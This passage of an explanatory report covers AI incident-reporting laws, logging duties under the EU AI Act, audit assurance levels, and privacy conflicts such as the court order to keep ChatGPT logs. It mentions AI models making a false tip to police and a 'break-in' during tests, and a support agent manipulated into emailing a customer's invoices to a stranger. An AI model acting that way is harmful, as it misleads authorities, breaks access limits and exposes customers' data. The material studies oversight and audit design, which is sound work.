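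### State laws on frontier developers

In the United States, federal bills on advanced AI are still pending, so the binding rules come from the states. Three states have passed laws aimed at companies that build the most capable models.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
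| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

A company must recognise an incident before it can report it. Reportable incidents under SB 53 include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify which events a company must log or how often it must review the log.

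The false tip to the Philadelphia police was far too minor to be reportable under either law, but its timeline shows how the deadlines work. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police. If it had been reportable, a nine-day delay would have met California's limit and missed New York's. Neither law would have shortened the 72 days, because both deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident.

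A short reporting deadline can even give a company a reason to look less carefully for incidents, since it can't be late in reporting one it never found. Illinois's audits could partly correct this, because an outside auditor can ask how the company searches for incidents and needs records to check the answer. The law can therefore put pressure on companies with poor logs even if it doesn't mention logs.

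### Companion chatbots and signs of self-harm

Some state laws on companion chatbots do require action when a conversation shows signs of danger. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service.

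The operator must also publish the protocol, and from July 2027 it must report each year how many referrals it made. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help.

The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but triggered no action. A rule like California's, if it covered ChatGPT, would have required a referral each time Adam clearly expressed suicidal thoughts. But an operator could meet that part of the law by giving a crisis number 377 times, without anyone looking at the account or noticing that the flags were becoming more frequent.

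A repeated referral may still help someone, and it takes almost no effort. But a company might treat it as the whole response and never have a trained person review the account. The duty to warn the police raises harder questions, because it requires the company to give them information about the user.

### Whether log duties mainly look back

The law arguably treats logs as evidence for later use. Four of the seven articles in the first table are wholly or mainly about making, explaining or keeping records. Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events, but it does not require anyone to read the records as they arrive. The European draft explains traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system was working, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. Incident reports in Europe and the American states are also made after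 the harm.

The logs that the law requires are also the ones people use to oversee a system while it runs. Article 12 names monitoring in operation as a purpose of logging, and Article 26 requires the deployer to do that monitoring and to suspend the system if it seems to present a risk. A person who can't see what the system is doing won't know when to stop it. In the recruitment example, the entries that triggered the alert in the first week are the same ones that would help a rejected applicant prove discrimination.

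This reply shows that the duties are not purely retrospective, but it doesn't show that they will prevent much harm. On the timing condition, the law requires a log and a way to stop the system, but none of the articles specifies how quickly an event must reach the person overseeing the system or how quickly that person must respond. Reading the log weekly might be adequate for the large employer, because its harm develops over weeks and people can still reverse it. But if an agent in a high-risk use could send out an applicant's medical details in five seconds, a deployer that read the log weekly could have a complete record, a trained overseer and a working stop button and still fail to prevent the disclosure.

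Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, and a strict regulator could use this to require a check before such a message is sent. It would be easier for providers if the standard settled this first. The European draft already has a clause on events that help deployers monitor a system in operation. That clause could require the provider to state, for each kind of event, how long it takes to reach the overseer and how long the stop takes to work. A deployer could then compare the total with the time to harm, and add a check before any action that could cause harm sooner than the overseer could stop it.

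## Who may read the records: audits and privacy

An overseer who has to stop a system in time must be able to read its log, and so must anyone who later checks the overseer's work. But each extra reader can also see what customers wrote. The shop's log of the leaked invoices, for example, contains a customer's complaint, an email address and a customer number.

### What auditability means

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. They distinguish it from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Even if the shop published its agent's prompt and had the model explain every email in plain words, an auditor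 would need a log and a written rule to check those explanations against. A closed model can be auditable if the auditor gets its documents and logs and has a standard to apply.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of an international meeting on AI safety research that May. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) require that an agent's decisions and actions stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties throughout and after execution". An archive that people can open only after a complaint would not meet this requirement, because authorised parties must also be able to check the agent while it is running. The definition doesn't include a standard for the agent's actions, so the shop could meet it by reconstructing every step of ticket 4471. But if the shop had no rule about sending invoices to a new address, it would still fail the definition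 by Verma and colleagues.

Bengio and colleagues divide the work between three parties:

- Developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. They also build a screen where users can inspect what the agent did for them.
- Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts on them.
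- Whoever runs the *orchestration layer*, the software that passes work between several agents, keeps the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations.

If the shop's support agent hands refunds to a payment company's agent, and the shop runs the software connecting them, the shop must make sure run number 5512 appears in both logs.

Bengio and colleagues also report that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions, though Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does not mention tamper evidence. They cite Google's warning that logs become targets for attackers because they hold users' inputs and the details of tool calls. If the shop logged everything on the developers' list, its log would be more useful to an investigator, but it would also be more valuable to an attacker.

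### Four kinds of reader

| Reader | Access it needs | What it can conclude with less |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Current entries, the context of a flag, and the power to stop a step | From tool calls alone, that invoices went to an unfamiliar address, but not whether the customer asked for this |
| The affected person | Every use of their own data, and who received it | From their own entries, that a disclosure happened, but not why or how many others it affected |
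| An independent auditor | Records the auditor selects, a second record to compare them with, and staff to interview | From records the company selected, only that those records follow the rules |
| A court or regulator | The power to make a company keep records and hand them over | From a refusal or a gap, sometimes an inference against the company |

Staff can often act without reading any conversation. For example, a program can show them that an agent queried invoices and then emailed an address that isn't on file, and they can hold the email on that basis. They need to read the ticket only to decide whether to release the email.

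Giving the affected person the right access is harder. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI proposal for an *action ledger*, a list that lets users check what an agent has done for them without approving each step. In the leak, however, the user is the stranger who wrote the ticket, so the ledger would show the stranger that the invoices had been sent. The account holder never spoke to the agent, so the shop would have to notify them at the address on file, or they would have to ask. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of their personal data and to know who has received it, normally within a month, but most people won't ask unless they already suspect something.

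Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not find companies' internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. But Bogen writes in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that the most independent auditors often can't see the logging data they need to check whether a company's account matches what its system does. An outside auditor might, for example, receive a spreadsheet of approved emails and have no way to find one sent without approval.

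### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much an audit of a leading AI company can establish.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
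| AAL-2 | Months; samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; all models, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
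| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs everywhere, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer of frontier systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They are very uncertain about the costs.

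The difference between the first two levels matters for a case like the Tumbler Ridge account. An auditor who could only query ChatGPT would never learn that staff had reportedly recommended calling the police. An AAL-2 auditor can read escalation logs and interview reviewers, but would still have to pick the right cases. Suppose a company closed 5,000 escalated cases in a year and overruled its reviewers in 50 of them, or 1%:

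```
chance that a random sample includes an overruled case
  sample of 60:    1 − 0.99^60   ≈ 45%
  sample of 300:   1 − 0.99^300  ≈ 95%
```

If the log has a field for "reviewer overruled", the auditor can read all 50 such records instead of sampling. Adding this simple field can therefore help more than increasing the audit budget, as long as staff fill it in honestly.

The levels describe how closely an auditor looked, not how good the auditor's standard was. A very thorough audit could confirm that the shop keeps its logs for six months, and the shop could still go on leaking invoices.

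Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that writing fixed audit standards for AI is harmful because inconsistent standards multiply, companies ignore them, and the technology outgrows them. A standard suited to ChatGPT in 2022 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and added images. They want a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods and examines companies' safety culture. They fear that without one, audits will become "safety washing", which makes a company look careful without making it so.

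Bogen gives the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools using a specified measure of bias. The law makes it easy to compare employers, but people still dispute whether the measure is informative, and such an audit is unlikely to find a new form of discrimination. An employer can therefore pass and sincerely believe its tool is fair, even if the tool discriminates in a way the audit doesn't measure.

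Brundage and colleagues share much of this worry. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, and they want audit findings to expire when the system changes. They would still begin auditing now, although they concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. Starting early seems right for audits that find problems, because a working exploit or a missing safeguard is informative whatever the standard. Audits that find nothing can mislead customers, because a company can advertise "independently audited" after three weeks of queries and few customers will ask which level the audit was.

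### Erasure and data minimisation

Audits need records, but data protection law pushes companies to keep fewer of them. Under the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation*, a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and it is hard to justify keeping data only because it might be useful one day. The principle of *storage limitation* stops the company from keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.

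People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. A recruitment tool's provider could rely on the AI Act's minimum retention period once it applies. The shop's support agent probably falls outside that rule, so the shop needs its own reason for keeping ticket 4471. Investigating wrongly sent invoices is a good reason to keep the ticket for a few months, but not for ten years.

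A company that keeps more data than it needs also can't control who will eventually want it. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger comments on a lawsuit unrelated to safety. He says that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI products. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, which a Manhattan federal court now handles together. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of them.

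Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say that it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

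According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order suspended these deletions for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for most businesses using its models through the API, the interface for other companies' software. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with a *zero-retention* contract, whose inputs and outputs OpenAI never stores. OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It did not say whether the order broke the GDPR, only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not fit its privacy standards.

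In June, District Judge Sidney Stein declined to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. People also delete chats about an illness or a marriage, and the order covered those too.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever their users were. The European exception probably reflects the GDPR, because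 an American court order is not a legal obligation under EU law.

The dispute then moved from keeping chats to reading them. Lee (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the news organisations asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused, because chats without any news text could still show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found them adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material.

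OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) gives the dates of the sampled chats as December 2022 to November 2024, so they all predate the preservation order. The plaintiffs could ask for them because OpenAI had kept them in the ordinary course of business, so storing less would have protected those users better than any argument in court.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence and had misrepresented its ability to search its logs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and presented its limits on sharing logs as protection for users (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). It filed its opposition in August. The sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). Both sides have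 asked Stein to decide the main copyright question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

Litigation can make records public, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping the shooter's chats sealed: a Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. Judge Corley rejected all three. The complaints must be on the public record by 8 December, with only weapons instructions and one name removed. The public has a strong interest in these chats, but the ruling means that a company can't promise its users that a court will keep their conversations sealed.

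### People who stop asking for help

People may never start a conversation if they expect a stranger to read it. Bengio and colleagues list monitoring that identifies vulnerable users as a research priority for mental health, and those users have the most to lose from being watched.

Suppose 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts would confide in a chatbot. The conversation itself helps 200 of them, and trained reviewers who read flagged chats would help 20 more. If a share d of the 1,000 stays away because of the reviewers, the two arrangements help equally many people when

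```
1,000 × (1 − d) × 22%  =  1,000 × 20%
                    d  ≈  9%
```

If more than one person in 11 stays away, the reviewers do more harm than good. If the conversation helped only 50 people and the reviewers helped another 50, reviewing would be worthwhile until half the users stayed away. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people who stay away find no help elsewhere. The parents in the Raine case allege that the conversations made things worse, and if that is common, some people would be better off staying away. The deterrence argument therefore depends on how good the chatbot is, and a company that makes this argument should be able to show that its chatbot helps people in distress.

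### What each compromise gives up

Suppose that dana.reyes@postbox belongs to a stranger, that the shop's monitor flagged nothing, and that the real account holder complains 45 days later.

| Compromise | What the shop gives up | Would it still reveal the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction of names and addresses | The details that give an entry its meaning | No, if every address becomes "[email]" |
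| Deletion after 30 days | Any harm that surfaces later | No, the entries are gone by day 45 |
| Storing only flagged sessions | Whatever the monitor misses | No, the monitor flagged nothing |
| Aggregate analysis | Individual cases | Not a single leak, but perhaps a series |
| Sealed access | Routine searching | Yes, once the complaint gives someone a reason to open the record |
| Zero retention at the model provider | A second record outside the shop | Yes, if the shop keeps its own log |

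Storing only flagged sessions would remove most of the private material, but it would also delete harmful sessions that nobody has noticed yet. With the error rates of GPT-5.6 Sol from the earlier tests, the shop would keep about 1,760 of its 10,000 weekly tickets and delete the rest, including about two of the ten harmful ones.

For aggregate analysis, a program summarises or classifies each conversation, and people see only totals for groups above a certain size. If the shop normally emails invoices to 12 new addresses a week, a thirteenth would not stand out. A thief who worked through 50 customer numbers would raise the total to 62, and the shop would notice. OpenAI offered the news organisations similar high-level data on how people used ChatGPT in the sample, along with targeted searches, but they turned down both. Totals computed by the other side are hard to check without the underlying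 chats.

A better redaction would keep the answer to the question that matters. Before the program removes the address, it can compare it with the one on file and store the result:

```
run=5512  step=3  tool=send_email
          args={to: address-7f3a, attach: invoices}
          recipient_on_file=no
```

The label "address-7f3a" is a hash of the address made with the shop's secret key, and it is the same wherever the address appears. The shop can write to the account holder at the old address and ask whether they requested the invoices, without anyone having to read the ticket. If the program makes the comparison before step 3, the shop can send that message before the invoices are sent. A thief could get around this by first persuading the agent to change the address on file, so the shop would also have to log those changes and treat a recent one as suspicious.

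I would start with the comparison, and have the shop keep a sealed copy of the full ticket for a few months before deleting it. The comparison reveals the leak early, and the sealed copy lets someone investigate it.

### Whether harm can be detected without readable conversations

The shop's solution works because someone knew in advance which question to ask. Privacy advocates and safety teams disagree mainly about how many serious harms can be found with questions chosen in advance.

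Some evidence favours deleting the text of conversations. The scoring software described in the Raine complaint would have worked just as well if OpenAI had deleted each message a second after scoring it. On the complaint's figures, the weekly count of flags would have been enough to bring in a trained person, and that count contains no conversation text.

The same complaint also contains the best evidence on the other side. A weekly count could not have shown what Adam's last image meant, because that depended on months of earlier messages. A running summary might have, but one detailed enough to explain the image would contain nearly as much private information as the chats.

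Deleting records quickly makes it especially hard to find harms that nobody was looking for. A 30-day deletion rule would have destroyed the transcripts of the fourth break-in by Anthropic's models and of the false tip to the Philadelphia police before anyone thought to search for them.

However, those transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests and contained nothing customers had confided. Companies can keep test transcripts for years with almost no loss of privacy. Records of an agent's tool calls pose the next-lowest privacy risk, since a list of emails sent and databases queried usually reveals less than a conversation. The privacy objection is strongest for private conversations, and the 2026 discoveries provide the least evidence about those.

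OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even the company could not read them, while fully automated systems looked for safety problems. Only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. The announcement included no test results or description of how the detection would work. The detector needs readable text at some point, perhaps on the user's own device, where someone with a modified app could switch it off. Reviewers need to read the conversation to tell a crime novel from a real plan. The company would therefore still hold readable copies of flagged chats, including those of innocent users, and a court could order it to hand them over.

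A company could test this with closed cases. It would give one team the full conversations from a few hundred cases, some harmful and some harmless, and another team only the flags, counts and tool calls. If the second team found nearly as many of the harms, there would be much less reason to keep readable chats. The test would have to include some cases that the company discovered by accident, because if every case came from a flagged account, the team with only the flags would have an advantage.
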